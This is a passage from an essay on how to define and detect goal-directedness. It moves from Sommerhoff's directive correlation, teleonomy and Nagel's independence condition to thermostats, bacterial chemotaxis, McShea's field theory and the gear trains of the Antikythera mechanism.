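The definition has four ingredients. *C* is some earlier condition that could have taken any value in a set *S*. *E* is the state of the surroundings at a later moment, *R* is the system's response at that moment, and *G* is an outcome that comes later still. Write *e*(*c*) and *r*(*c*) for the surroundings and the response that follow when *C* has the value *c*. In a slightly simplified form, *R* is directively correlated with *E* with respect to *G*, over the set *S*, if two conditions hold:

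1. Different values of *C* in *S* lead to different values of both *E* and *R*.
2. For any *c* and *c*′ in *S*, the surroundings *e*(*c*) combined with the response *r*(*c*′) lead to *G* if and only if *c* = *c*′.

For the self-aiming gun, *C* is the ship's course when the sensor reads it, *E* is the course the ship is still on when the gun fires, *R* is the bearing of the barrel, and *G* is a hit. In the earlier example, the ship bears 40 degrees when the gun fires, and the shell takes three steps to arrive.

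| Ship's course when the gun fires | Barrel at 28 | Barrel at 40 | Barrel at 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees left per step | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Standing still | Miss | Hit | Miss |
| 4 degrees right per step | Miss | Miss | Hit |

Whichever course the ship is on, the gun turns to the bearing that produces the hit in that row. The second condition depends on the misses. If the gun fired a shell powerful enough to destroy everything in the harbour, every cell would be a hit, and the condition would fail because the barrel's direction would make no difference.

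Sommerhoff's definition doesn't require feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the frog that strikes at a fly as an example of purposeful behaviour without feedback, and it satisfies the definition because the fly's position determines the direction of the strike. The ferry and the clockwork barrel fail the definition if *S* includes days when the ferry stops, because the barrel doesn't respond to the ferry.

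No single fixed gun is directively correlated with the movements of ships, because its bearing stays the same whatever they do. But suppose the engineers surveyed the channels before installing the guns. If a channel had run 20 degrees further east, they would have pointed its gun 20 degrees further east. The directions of the channels at the time of the survey can then serve as *C*, and there was a directive correlation between the terrain and the engineers' work. The photograph, which shows eight bearings that match eight channels, is good evidence for this correlation. But it doesn't show the alternatives that the definition refers to, which here are the bearings the engineers would have chosen if the channels had run differently.

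A tripwire across each channel that fires that channel's gun would give the fort a directive correlation of its own, because the channel the ship enters would determine which gun fires. There are eight possible circumstances and eight responses, and in each circumstance only one gun would hit the ship. The fort would achieve the same result as the self-aiming gun by selecting a gun instead of measuring an error and adjusting its aim, but it could deal with only eight situations.

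So directive correlation comes in degrees, depending on how large *S* is. Even the self-aiming gun has limits, because a fast enough boat will move faster than the barrel can turn. This flexibility is useful, but an observer has to decide which circumstances to include. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a leading cyberneticist, restated the definition in set theory in his journal in 1958 and tried another version in 1959, according to the index page *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* at ashby.info.

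### Heat, noise and shape

The choice of circumstances matters most when two or more possible goals always occur together. Every ship that passes the self-aiming gun is hot, noisy and ship-shaped. The gun's sensor might respond to any of these, and an observer couldn't tell which from a perfect record of a thousand ships. On Sommerhoff's definition, the gun's bearing is directively correlated with the ship's course with respect to hitting the hot thing, the noisy thing and the ship-shaped thing, because all three are the same outcome in those circumstances.

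To find out, the observer has to enlarge the set by separating the properties, as the noisemaker did for the torpedo. Suppose she places a burning raft at 30 degrees, a loudspeaker on a buoy at 60 and a wooden silhouette at 90, and the gun swings to 60. It might be following noise, or it might be averaging the three bearings, since (30 + 60 + 90)/3 = 60. She can tell which by swapping the loudspeaker and the silhouette.

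| Position of the decoys | Gun follows heat | Gun follows noise | Gun follows shape | Gun averages all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, noise and shape all at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Heat at 30, noise at 60, shape at 90 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Heat at 30, noise at 90, shape at 60 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 60 |

The last two rows together give a different result for each of the four guns, though neither row does so alone. Another kind of gun, one that moved only when heat, noise and shape came from the same place, would ignore all the decoys, and the observer might think it was broken. To identify such a gun, she would have to start with a complete ship and take away one property at a time. The tests also can't rule out a property she hasn't thought of. If the raft, the buoy and the silhouette all carry the navy's radio beacons, the gun may be following radio signals.

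Some properties always occur together. By Archimedes' principle, a floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so a gun that always aimed at the heaviest floating object would also always aim at the one that displaced the greatest weight of water. No decoy could show which property it was tracking. A behaviourist can reasonably say that these are two descriptions of one goal. An internalist might say that they are different goals, and that which one the gun has depends on whether its circuits calculate the weight of the ship or of the water. This dispute doesn't arise in the same way for heat and noise, because the two guns would behave differently if someone set fire to a raft.

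As with the torpedo, knowing what the sensor responds to isn't enough to determine what the gun's goal was. That also depends on whether we define the goal by how the gun behaves only in normal circumstances or also in ones an experimenter invents. In a harbour without burning rafts, "it follows ships" predicts the gun's behaviour just as well as "it follows heat".

### Teleonomy and the charge of circularity

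These tests describe what the gun does without explaining why. An observer could establish that it follows heat before knowing whether it contains a feedback loop, a table of bearings or a hidden gunner. Thompson had argued that description should come before explanation three decades earlier than the FRIAM thread, in a dispute over the word "teleonomy".

Biologists usually credit the word "teleonomic" to Colin Pittendrigh, who studied biological clocks. In 1958 he complained that biologists would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. They thought the second statement made the egg-laying a cause of the journey. Pittendrigh considered this a mistake, because describing something as directed towards an end doesn't imply that the end causes it. He suggested calling such systems "teleonomic" to avoid that implication.

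Pittendrigh believed he had invented the term "teleonomy", but Hennig (2011) found in *Teleonomy* that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used it in 1937. Allport disliked the habit of explaining behaviour by inner traits. Instead of saying that a man shouts because he has an aggressive disposition, Allport wanted to describe what the man habitually seems to be trying to do. Both he and Pittendrigh wanted a way to describe directed behaviour before explaining it.

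Pittendrigh had used "teleonomic" for something that needed explaining, but Ernst Mayr built an explanation into the definition. He called a process teleonomic if a program guides it towards an end, and "teleomatic" if external forces take it to an end, as gravity takes a falling stone to the ground. On his view, a bird's migration is teleonomic because the bird carries a program for it. Evolution isn't teleonomic, because no program guides it towards a goal fixed in advance. Mayr meant to separate respectable talk of goals from mystical talk of cosmic purpose.

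Thompson's *The Misappropriation of Teleonomy* (1987) objects to this. Thompson argues that biologists who tied "teleonomy" to natural selection or cybernetics brought back the "most crippling weakness of teleological thought", because they had no way to identify goal-directed processes independently of the explanation they favoured. Circular reasoning continued to concern him, and Clark University's *Reflections on Behavioral Design* lists a 2001 commentary called "Avoiding vicious circularity requires more than a modicum of care".

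Suppose a biologist says that a swallow's flight south is goal-directed because a program guides it, and defines "goal-directed" as "guided by a program". The explanation is circular because it amounts to saying that a program guides the flight because a program guides it. The definition alone would make this true, so it isn't a discovery about swallows. The same thing happens if someone defines an adaptation as a product of natural selection and then says that natural selection explains adaptations.

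Hennig adds that such a definition makes it hard to find out that an explanation is wrong, because nobody could give up the explanation without changing the topic. Suppose engineers define goal-directed guns as guns controlled by feedback, and then discover that a gun which has followed ships for years works some other way. They ought to conclude that their explanation was wrong, but under their definition they have to say that the gun was never goal-directed, even though it still follows ships.

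The best reply to Thompson is that scientists often define a kind of thing by its cause without arguing in a circle. Doctors now define measles by its virus, but "the virus causes measles" was a discovery, because they could already identify patients by the rash. Mayr could say the same about programs. Biologists first identify goal-directed behaviour by its plasticity and persistence, then look inside the system, and if they keep finding programs, they may make the program part of the definition.

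This reply answers the charge of circularity wherever people can identify the behaviour and its cause independently. Feedback easily meets this condition, since an engineer can trace a loop through a gun's wiring without knowing what the gun is supposed to hit. It is less clear that Mayr's programs do. He defined a program as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it towards an end. Hennig remarks that Mayr says little here about programs beyond their role in making a process end-directed. If biologists can recognize a program only by the end it leads to, the explanation is circular again. Mayr would need to specify programs by something else, such as a particular kind of DNA sequence, and then show that goal-directed behaviour depends on them.

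Thompson's own definition has the opposite problem. He proposed that teleonomy should be the descriptive study of how processes and structures are organized, without reference to any particular explanation. He wanted people to be able to recognize natural design, a fit that looks designed but has no designer, before they explained it. Later writers, including Allen and Bekoff (1994) in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, returned to this idea. Hennig objects that the definition leaves out ends. It would cover a chemist's description of the lattice of a salt crystal, which nobody would call teleonomy.

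Hennig instead proposes limiting teleonomy to ends that can describe the process itself. A woman who swings an axe to chop wood is already chopping wood, so chopping wood is an internal end of what she is doing. If she wants the wood for a fire, the fire is an external end, because she isn't yet making a fire by chopping. Similarly, a bird that arranges sticks is building a nest, but it isn't laying eggs, even if it builds the nest in order to lay them. By this test, following the ship is an internal end of the gun's movements, and sinking the ship is an external one until the gun fires. Hennig admits that the boundary is not sharp. Two observers could disagree about whether a gun that follows an enemy ship is already defending the harbour.

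Directive correlation meets both demands reasonably well. It specifies an outcome, as Hennig requires, and it doesn't refer to natural selection, programs or feedback, so any of them could turn out to explain the correlation. But the definition also covers what would have happened if *C* had been different, so it goes beyond describing what an observer has seen. For the fixed guns, what would have happened depends on how the engineers would have responded to another set of channels.

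## The marble, the thermostat and the bacterium: which self-correcting systems have goals

If you push a marble up the side of a bowl in any direction, it rolls back to the bottom. It also ends up there if you drop it in from the rim. The marble therefore has persistence and plasticity, the properties used to identify the ship as the torpedo's goal. Yet hardly anyone thinks the marble is trying to get to the bottom. Anyone who defines goals by behaviour must either accept that the marble has a goal or find a further requirement that it doesn't meet.

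### Nagel's independence condition

Ernest Nagel thought the marble's variables lacked a certain kind of independence. As Okasha explains, Nagel followed Sommerhoff in adding a third requirement to persistence and plasticity, which he called "orthogonality". Roughly, one variable registers the disturbance and another compensates for it, and the laws of physics must let each take any value, within limits, whatever the value of the other.

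Nagel's example was the proportion of water in human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent. If someone drinks a litre of water, the kidneys excrete more. Physics alone doesn't guarantee this, and it doesn't happen in a patient with kidney failure. The amount drunk and the amount excreted are independent in Nagel's sense, and they match in a healthy person because of how the body is organized.

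The marble fails this test. Once it is three centimetres from the bottom, its weight and the slope there fix the force that pulls it back, so the force can't be absent or point the other way. According to Lee and McShea (2020) in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Nagel's reason is that the ball has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to one another.

A thermostat passes Nagel's test because the window can be open or shut and the boiler on or off, and all four combinations are physically possible. A blown fuse can leave the boiler off with the window open, and a stuck switch can keep it running with the window shut. The wiring normally prevents these mismatches, but that doesn't count against the thermostat, because the wiring is the kind of organization Nagel wanted to pick out.

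However, the thermostat passes only because we imagined it broken. While it works, the room's temperature determines what the boiler does as strictly as the marble's position determines the force on it. We could also imagine flattening the bowl, so that no force would push a marble three centimetres from the centre back towards it. Nagel could reply that this replaces the system with a different one, whereas a boiler with a blown fuse is still the same boiler. That seems right, but it relies on a judgement about which changes leave a system the same.

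Delay is a better way to distinguish the thermostat from the marble. After the window opens, the room cools for a few minutes before the boiler starts, whereas the force on the marble changes at the same instant as its position. But delay can't be the whole difference, since a faster thermostat wouldn't have less of a goal.

The condition picks out a real difference in structure, but it is awkward for Nagel. He wanted people to be able to recognize goal-directedness by watching, and they can't tell which combinations a thermostat's wiring excludes by watching it work.

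### A room and a marble with the same equation

An example with invented numbers shows how little the watching can settle. A room loses heat at 0.1 degrees an hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. It has a proportional heater, which works harder the further the room is below its setting. This one warms the room by 0.9 degrees an hour for every degree below 20. If *T* is the temperature of the room and *U* the temperature outside, then

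d*T*/d*t* = −0.1(*T* − *U*) + 0.9(20 − *T*).

When it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 18. At that temperature it loses 1.8 degrees an hour, and the heater adds 1.8 because the room is 2 degrees below the setting of 20. When it is −10 outside, the room settles at 17, where the loss and the heating are both 2.7. The room never reaches 20 in cold weather because the heater runs only when the room is below the setting. A more responsive heater would make the gap smaller but wouldn't close it.

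A marble in a shallow bowl of thick syrup creeps to the lowest point without overshooting. A ruler lies across the bowl with its 20-centimetre mark above the centre. If the syrup has the right thickness and the bowl is level, the marble's position *x* on the ruler changes at 20 − *x* centimetres an hour. Tilting the bowl moves the lowest point, so the rate becomes 18 − *x* with a slight tilt and 17 − *x* with a steeper one.

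The same equations describe the room. The rate of change of its temperature, *T*, simplifies to 18 − *T* when it is 0 outside and to 17 − *T* when it is −10, so colder weather lowers the temperature at which the room settles, just as the tilt shifts the marble's resting point. If it is 0 outside and the room starts at 10 degrees, and the marble starts at the 10-centimetre mark with the slight tilt, both reach 15.1 after one hour, 16.9 after two and 17.6 after three.

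Temperature and position may seem too different to compare, so suppose another room has no heater but stands above a huge cellar of water at 20 degrees and exchanges heat with it through the floor at 0.9 per hour per degree. This room has no sensor or comparator, yet in cold weather its temperature follows the same equation as the heated room's. The rooms differ only in hot weather. When it is 30 degrees outside, the cellar keeps its room at 21, but the heated room rises to 30 because its heater can't cool.

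A better heater would also respond to a running total of past error, which engineers call integral feedback. Suppose it adds 0.2 degrees an hour for every degree-hour of shortfall so far. An hour spent 2 degrees too cold counts as two degree-hours. The room can no longer settle at 18, because the total would keep growing and the heater would keep getting hotter. It can settle only where the error is zero. If the outside temperature drops suddenly from 0 to −10, the room dips to about 19.2 after two hours and then climbs back to 20.

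| System | Settles at, with 0 outside or a slight tilt | Settles at, with −10 outside or a steeper tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Room with no heating | 0 | −10 |
| Room with the proportional heater | 18 | 17 |
| Room above the warm cellar | 18 | 17 |
| Marble in syrup | 18 | 17 |
| Room whose heater accumulates past error | 20 | 20 |

An observer therefore couldn't tell from a winter's record of temperatures whether a room had a proportional heater or a warm cellar. The room settles at 18 degrees on one day and 17 on another, and the observer couldn't infer from those temperatures that the heater's dial is set to 20 on both days.

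A marble can also behave like the heater that accumulates error, which looks like a better candidate for having a goal because it gets the room back to the same temperature in any weather. If we replace the syrup with something thinner, the marble has some momentum, and we can record its speed instead of its position. When the table tilts, the marble speeds up, slows down and stops. Its speed returns to exactly zero however steep the tilt is. With suitable numbers, the speed obeys the same equation as the room's error, with the marble's displacement corresponding to the heater's running total, yet nobody would say that the marble has the goal of keeping still.

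An observer who is allowed to interfere can better tell the two rooms apart. If she holds a candle under the heater's thermometer, the heater shuts down and the room gets cold, because the heater responds to the thermometer's reading, which the candle makes wrong. She can't do this in the room above the cellar, which has no thermometer.

*Mistakes in action* (2025), whose authors include David Oderberg and Christopher Austin, makes this feature central to goal-directedness. On this view, "markers" for a condition, rather than the condition itself, start and stop a goal-directed action. Blood platelets, for example, have to act when a vessel is injured, but they are activated by a short sequence of amino acids that reliably accompanies injury. Because a marker can occur without the condition, an organism that relies on one can make mistakes, and other organisms can exploit it by mimicking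 the marker.

Being able to make mistakes is a stricter test than being able to fail. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, point out that we say an acorn aims at becoming an oak partly because most acorns are eaten by squirrels instead. A marble can also fail, if a crumb stops it halfway down, but nothing could mislead it about where the bottom is. The thermostat passes the stricter test, although *Mistakes in action* concentrates on survival goals, such as nourishing the body's tissues, and a thermostat has none.

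### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can find its way to a higher concentration of food even though it can't steer. It swims in a roughly straight line, which biologists call a run, then tumbles on the spot and sets off in a new direction. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope in 1972 and found that runs lasted a little under a second on average and tumbles about a seventh of a second. A tumble changed the cell's direction by an average of 68 degrees, compared with the 90 degrees expected if the new direction were random.

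The cell climbs by adjusting when it tumbles. When the concentration is rising, it delays the next tumble, so runs that happen to go the right way last longer than the others. The cell is only about two thousandths of a millimetre long, so the difference in concentration between its two ends is tiny, and it compares concentrations at different times instead. Experiments that Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg published in 1986 showed that the cell in effect compares the concentration over the last second with that over the three seconds before it.

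This method can go wrong. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland quickly mixed a related bacterium, *Salmonella*, into a solution with more attractant. The concentration was now the same everywhere, so there was no gradient to climb. The cells still swam smoothly for a while, as they do when swimming up one. The bacterium uses a rise in concentration over time as a sign that it is swimming in the right direction, but here the rise came from the mixing.

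To notice a rise, the cell needs a record of the recent past, and it keeps one in chemical tags called methyl groups on its receptors. Active receptors make the cell tumble. Attractant makes them less active, so the cell tumbles less. One enzyme adds methyl groups, which make the receptors more active again, and another removes them from receptors that are active. In a simplified model, with *a* for the receptors' activity, *a*₀ for its normal level and *m* for the number of methyl groups,

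d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*₀ − *a*).

Whatever the concentration of attractant, the number of methyl groups stops changing only when the activity is back at *a*₀, and the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling. Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed in 2000 that this is integral feedback, with the number of methyl groups corresponding to the heater's running total.

This feedback returns the receptors' activity to normal, but people would say the bacterium's goal is to reach food. The cell moves towards food only because the feedback is slow. If the methyl groups adjusted instantly, the receptors' activity would never leave its normal level, and the cell would tumble at the same rate in every direction and get nowhere. So in a system with negative feedback, the goal of the behaviour can differ from the reference state of the loop. The reference state was the best candidate for the torpedo's goal once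 the ship had gone, but biologists wouldn't accept it as the bacterium's goal.

### McShea's theory of fields

According to Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, the marble does have a goal, though only to a low degree. He has been developing his theory since 2012, in recent years with Gunnar Babcock. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) argue that a larger physical structure, which they call a field, always surrounds and guides a goal-directed thing. The field is a chemical gradient for the bacterium, the sound spreading from the ship for the homing torpedo, and the earth's magnetism for a sea turtle. They call this guidance from above "upper direction", as opposed to the sideways push of one billiard ball on another.

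The theory explains persistence and plasticity by the field's size. The sound surrounds the torpedo wherever it goes, so if a current drags it off course, the sound can still redirect it. For the same reason, the torpedo can start from anywhere within range.

Babcock and McShea accept that the torpedo's electronics matter, but they distinguish the mechanism that turns the rudder from the guidance about which way to turn. Nothing inside the torpedo contains the ship's position. Young sunflowers, which follow the sun from east to west during the day, are another example. Their cells do the bending, and the plants have an internal daily rhythm, but they stop moving this way when growers keep them under a fixed light in a greenhouse.

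The theory is most interesting when applied to embryos, because it places the guidance of development outside the cells, while people usually suppose that the genes are in control. The genes in a cell contain no information about where in the embryo that cell is. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) uses the example of the early fruit fly embryo. Its cells release molecules that form gradients along the whole embryo, and these gradients guide where the segments, head and limbs will form. The gradients are outside the cells they guide but inside the embryo. McShea and Babcock think that most disputes over "internal" and "external" purposes arise because people don't specify what the purposes are internal or external to.

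One worry is that fields are too easy to find. Babcock and McShea count the skin of a balloon as a field for the gas inside, and the customs that govern paying for chewing gum as a field for the customer. They reply that they are observing that the agreed examples of goal-directed things have this arrangement, not offering a definition, and they leave open whether everything with the arrangement has a goal. That is a fair reply, but it means the theory alone can't settle whether the marble has one. McShea and Babcock accept that the marble and even hurricanes are goal-directed to some degree.

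A field also doesn't fully determine a system's goal. Some bacteria swim towards oxygen and others swim away from it, so in the same gradient they will gather at opposite ends. The gradient carries information about where there is more oxygen, but whether a cell swims there depends on how it is built. The thermostat is an even clearer case, because the air in the room carries information about the current temperature, but the target of 20 degrees is set on the dial.

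The thermostat is awkward for the theory in another way, because a small box controls the temperature of a much larger room. McShea could say that the air guides the box, which seems right but incomplete, because it is the air that returns to 20 degrees.

McShea and Babcock hold that a system's degree of goal-directedness depends on its architecture. The marble is a solid object in a gravitational field, so it has a single level of guidance. The bacterium has further levels inside it. A dung beetle, which uses the light of the Milky Way to keep to a straight line at night, has many levels, as well as separate systems for avoiding obstacles, finding mates and regulating its body. This ranking agrees with common sense, but it measures complexity, so a beetle with damaged eyes might wander in circles and still have almost as many levels as before.

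### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea measure degrees of goal-directedness by performance instead. They define persistence as the extent to which something moves towards its goal more often than chance would produce. If *G* of its *N* moves bring it closer, and *R* is the fraction that would do so if it moved at random, then persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*)/(1 − *R*).

A thing that moves at random scores 0, and one that never takes a wrong step scores 1. Along a line, *R* is a half in open space but has a different value near a wall, because the wall rules out some moves.

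To measure plasticity, they plot the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal and fit a straight line. If the line has slope *S*, plasticity is *Q* = 1/*S*. Something that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If every extra centimetre of starting distance adds four centimetres to the path, plasticity is 0.25.

They first tried the measures on recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a steady gradient of a chemical attractant. They noted each cell's position along the channel every half second and counted the moves towards the end with more attractant. In one typical stretch, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) were in that direction, which gives a persistence of about 0.045. Most of the channel gave values around 0.04. If all the moves were equally long, a cell with a persistence of 0.04 would be only four moves further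 up the gradient after a hundred.

Their other subject was a man who had to use one finger to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate. He started from the centre of a 17-by-9 grid of points, moved along the grid lines, and repeated the search 40 times with the source in different places. On average, he began to feel the warmth about four grid steps, or 10 centimetres, from the source.

| | Persistence | Plasticity |
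|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in the gradient | About 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the finishing line |
| Man searching for heat | 0.39 to 0.48 within four steps of the source; 0.09 to 0.26 from there to twelve steps | 0.18 |

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees, since the man was more persistent close to the source than far from it. They also conclude that it has at least two components, since the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity while the man had the reverse.

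The evidence for degrees is good, at least for these measures, but the evidence for two components is weaker. It compares two very different experiments, and Lee and McShea warn against reading much into the difference between the man and the bacteria. Some of that difference comes from the method, because the man could not move diagonally. To reach a source three points across and four points up, he needed at least seven steps, but Lee and McShea recorded the distance as five. Even a perfect searcher would have scored only 5/7, or about 0.71.

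The calculation, on the other hand, probably favored the bacteria, because it included only cells that reached an arbitrarily placed finishing line while the camera was following them. Cells that wandered for a long time dropped out. Lee and McShea see no reason to expect this to bias the slope systematically, but cells that start further away have more time to get lost, so the missing paths are likely to be long ones from distant starts. A control group of mutants that can't sense the attractant would show how much of the score comes from the selection.

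Their thought experiment makes a better case for two components, persistence and plasticity. One person always keeps a goal in mind but zigzags towards it, so nearly every step helps a little but the path is very long. Another drifts most of the time and occasionally makes a long dash straight at the goal. The zigzagger has high persistence and low plasticity, and the drifter has the opposite.

The marble in syrup would score higher than both the man and the bacteria. Every move brings it closer to the bottom, so its persistence is 1, and it takes the shortest path, so its plasticity is also 1. The marble is therefore perfectly goal-directed when judged by performance, even though it ranks last when judged by architecture. Lee and McShea avoid this absurd result by applying their measures only to systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They propose no score above which a system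 counts as goal-directed, so the measures can compare such systems but cannot identify them.

They also can't identify the goal, which the experimenter has to supply. Suppose the room with the proportional heater starts at 19 degrees when it is 0 outside. It cools towards 18. If the experimenter enters 20 as the goal, every move is in the wrong direction and persistence is −1. If she enters 18, persistence is 1. A researcher who chose the goal by looking for the highest score would choose the resting point, 18, and miss the dial setting, 20. The bacteria present a similar choice, because the attractant in the recordings was one that *E. coli* can't digest. The cells scored well if the goal was to approach the chemical, but they got no closer to food.

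### Fact, bias or heuristic

Okasha suspects that the search for a behavioural mark of goal-directedness fails because there may be no single property to find. He asks whether statements about goals in biology describe objective facts, result from a human bias, or are useful ways of thinking, and gives a different answer for each of three settings.

The first is the old debate about torpedoes, tadpoles and migrating birds. Mayr and Nagel both assumed they knew which processes were goal-directed and only had to explain what these had in common. Okasha gives reasons to doubt this. Biologists use the word "function" constantly but seldom use "goal-directed" as a technical term. The mechanisms behind the examples also have little in common, so learning how a salamander regrows a leg tells us nothing about how a salmon finds its native stream. And psychologists have found that people, from early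 childhood, see purposes where there are none. Perhaps we group the examples together only because they all remind us of a person who wants something.

He doesn't think persistence and plasticity can be what the group has in common, because human action often lacks them. People start things and lose interest, or change their minds when the first attempt fails. He thinks we still call their actions goal-directed because they come from a mental representation of a goal. He concludes that if goal-directedness is an objective property, the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the process. The state need not be conscious. But for this account to cover the tadpole, the genome would have to represent the frog, which is a much more controversial idea than a brain representing a place.

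The bacterium is also a hard case for this proposal. Its methyl groups record how much attractant there was a few seconds ago, and its normal receptor activity works as a reference, but neither obviously represents food.

The second setting is the study of animal minds, where "goal-directed" means guided by something like beliefs and desires. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests for it. The first is whether an animal stops working for a reward it no longer wants. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and keeps pressing after the experimenter has made the rat averse to that food, the pressing is only a habit. The second is whether the rat can learn that a different action has started to produce the food. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests. Okasha finds the second too demanding, since an animal might act on a desire without being able to learn what causes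 what.

He thinks that some animals do have goals in this sense, but that behaviour can look goal-directed when it isn't. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to survey the ground before they set off. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule based on whether horizontal lines are in view. Explaining the detours by the spider's plans would be anthropomorphic and would also hide how the detours work.

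The third setting is evolutionary biology, where people say that worker bees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be raised instead, though bees have no such desire. Okasha defends this way of talking as a heuristic because most organisms have what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that their traits evolved to serve one overall end, survival and reproduction. This talk misleads when that unity breaks down. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The ant's foraging serves the ant, but the climb serves the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, so no single goal explains both.

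Unity of purpose is a useful test because it applies to whole organisms and not to single movements. It doesn't help us decide whether a thermostat has goals, though, because any device that does only one thing passes the test automatically.

### How far ahead a system's model reaches

If goals depend on inner states, we can also grade systems by how much of the past and future those states cover. Some researchers have done this using the free energy principle, a mathematical framework associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It describes a living thing as if it had a model of what causes its sensations. A sensation is surprising when the model gives it a low probability *p*, and its surprise is defined as −ln *p*. A sensation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9.

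An organism usually can't calculate this surprise directly, so the framework uses a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise, the variational free energy:

*F* = −ln *p*(sensation) + *D*,

where *D* is zero or more and measures how far the organism's estimate of the causes is from the best one its model allows. It can lower *F* by improving its estimate or by acting so as to change the sensation. An animal that feels too hot can conclude that the day is hot, or it can move into the shade.

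This description fits too many systems. Its proponents accept that it also fits a cooling cup of tea and evolution by natural selection, so they propose a further distinction based on whether the system's model has temporal depth. The tea only responds to the temperature around it, and natural selection has no model of what would happen if it took another course. A person with a fever who takes a tablet expects to feel better in an hour and worse without it. She can compare actions she hasn't taken by their expected free energy, which is low when an action is likely to lead to an outcome she prefers or to tell her something she needs to know. On this proposal, a system is an agent in the full sense only if it can make such comparisons.

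Heaters can illustrate the scale. The proportional heater uses only the present error. The one that keeps a running total of the error also uses the past, as *E. coli* does over a few seconds. A third could contain an equation for the room's temperature and a weather forecast. If the room is at 10 degrees and the outside temperature will stay at 0 all night, this heater can calculate that starting at five in the morning will bring the room to 16.9 degrees by seven and that starting at four will bring it to 17.6, and then choose four. It would rank above the bacterium, which many biologists would find hard to accept.

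Proponents could reply that they are grading the ability to plan, and that a heater may well plan better than a microbe. That reply requires depth to be a fact about the system, but the framework describes things as if they had models, and a clever enough observer could write down a deep model for a shallow device. To show that the third heater looks ahead, an engineer would have to find the part that holds the forecast, alter it, and see the starting time change.

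## The Antikythera mechanism: inferring purpose from form alone

An engineer can learn a lot about a heater by holding a candle under its thermometer, but only if the heater works. Nobody alive has seen the Antikythera mechanism run. This box of Greek bronze gears sank with a Roman merchant ship in the first century BC. Sponge divers brought it up in 1901 as a corroded lump, which split open some months later. Modern replicas run, but they contain their builders' guesses about the missing parts. The only surviving ancient account of the device is the writing on it.

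Anyone who wants to know what the Antikythera mechanism was for has to reverse-engineer it, working back from how it is built to the problem its maker was trying to solve. The surviving evidence is 82 fragments, including 30 gearwheels with teeth about 1.5 millimetres long. They came from a case of roughly 33 by 18 by 10 centimetres, with dials on the front and back and an input on one side, probably turned by hand.

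### From teeth to months

When one wheel drives another, their numbers of teeth fix how fast the second one turns. A wheel with 64 teeth turns a wheel with 38 teeth 64/38 times for each turn of its own, and in a longer train these fractions multiply. The historian Derek de Solla Price published tooth counts in 1974, using the first X-rays of the device. In one train, 64 teeth drive 38, 48 drive 24 and 127 drive 32:

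64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19.

If the first wheel turns once a year, the last turns 254 times in 19 years, which is how many times the Moon goes round the zodiac in that period. The same 19 years contain almost exactly 235 lunar months, counted from new moon to new moon. The Babylonians knew this 19-year period, which we now call the Metonic cycle. Since 127 is prime and half of 254, a wheel with 127 teeth would be an odd choice for anyone who didn't need 254.

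The lower dial on the back took longer to explain. Pieces of its four-turn spiral scale survive, and in *Decoding an Ancient Computer* (Scientific American, 2009), the mathematician Tony Freeth recounts estimating from their spacing that the whole scale had between 220 and 225 divisions. The obvious candidate was 223, because the Babylonians had found that an eclipse is usually followed by a similar one 223 lunar months later, a period known as the Saros cycle.

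If that was right, the gears had to divide by 223. As 223 is also prime, they could do this only if some wheel had 223 teeth or a multiple of 223. A large wheel at the back had no function in earlier models of the device. An early estimate gave it 222 teeth, but Michael Wright, a curator at the Science Museum in London, had revised this to 223, and the astronomer Mike Edmunds confirmed his count.

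The full reconstruction came out in 2006. Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues, in *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism*, used three-dimensional X-ray scans to find 48 of the dial's divisions, from which they calculated a total of 223. In their model, the train from the yearly wheel to the eclipse pointer is

64/38 × 53/96 × 27/223 × 188/53 × 30/54 = 940/4237.

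The pointer should make four turns in 223 months. A year has 235/19 months, so the pointer should make 4/223 × 235/19 = 940/4237 of a turn each year. The match is exact but less impressive than it looks, because the 27-tooth wheel is lost and the researchers included it in their reconstruction to make the train work.

The two wheels with 53 teeth are better evidence. Dividing a circle into 53 parts is awkward, and the two 53s cancel in this train, so the eclipse pointer would be just as accurate if both wheels had 54 teeth. A designer who cared only about eclipses would have had no reason to choose 53.

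The reason turns out to be the Moon's changing speed. Seen from the earth, the Moon speeds up and slows down as it crosses the sky, and the place where it moves most slowly drifts round the zodiac about once in nine years. The two cycles give the rate of this drift. In a year the Moon goes round the zodiac 254/19 times. It also goes through 239 cycles of speed in every 223 months, so the difference is

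254/19 − (239 × 235)/(223 × 19) = 477/4237 turns a year,

and 477 is 9 × 53. The first three fractions of the eclipse train, which give the speed of the large wheel, also multiply to 477/4237. That wheel carries two small gears on axles about 1.1 millimetres apart, with a pin on one running in a slot on the other. The pin makes the second gear run ahead of the first and then fall behind it, by up to about 6.5 degrees.

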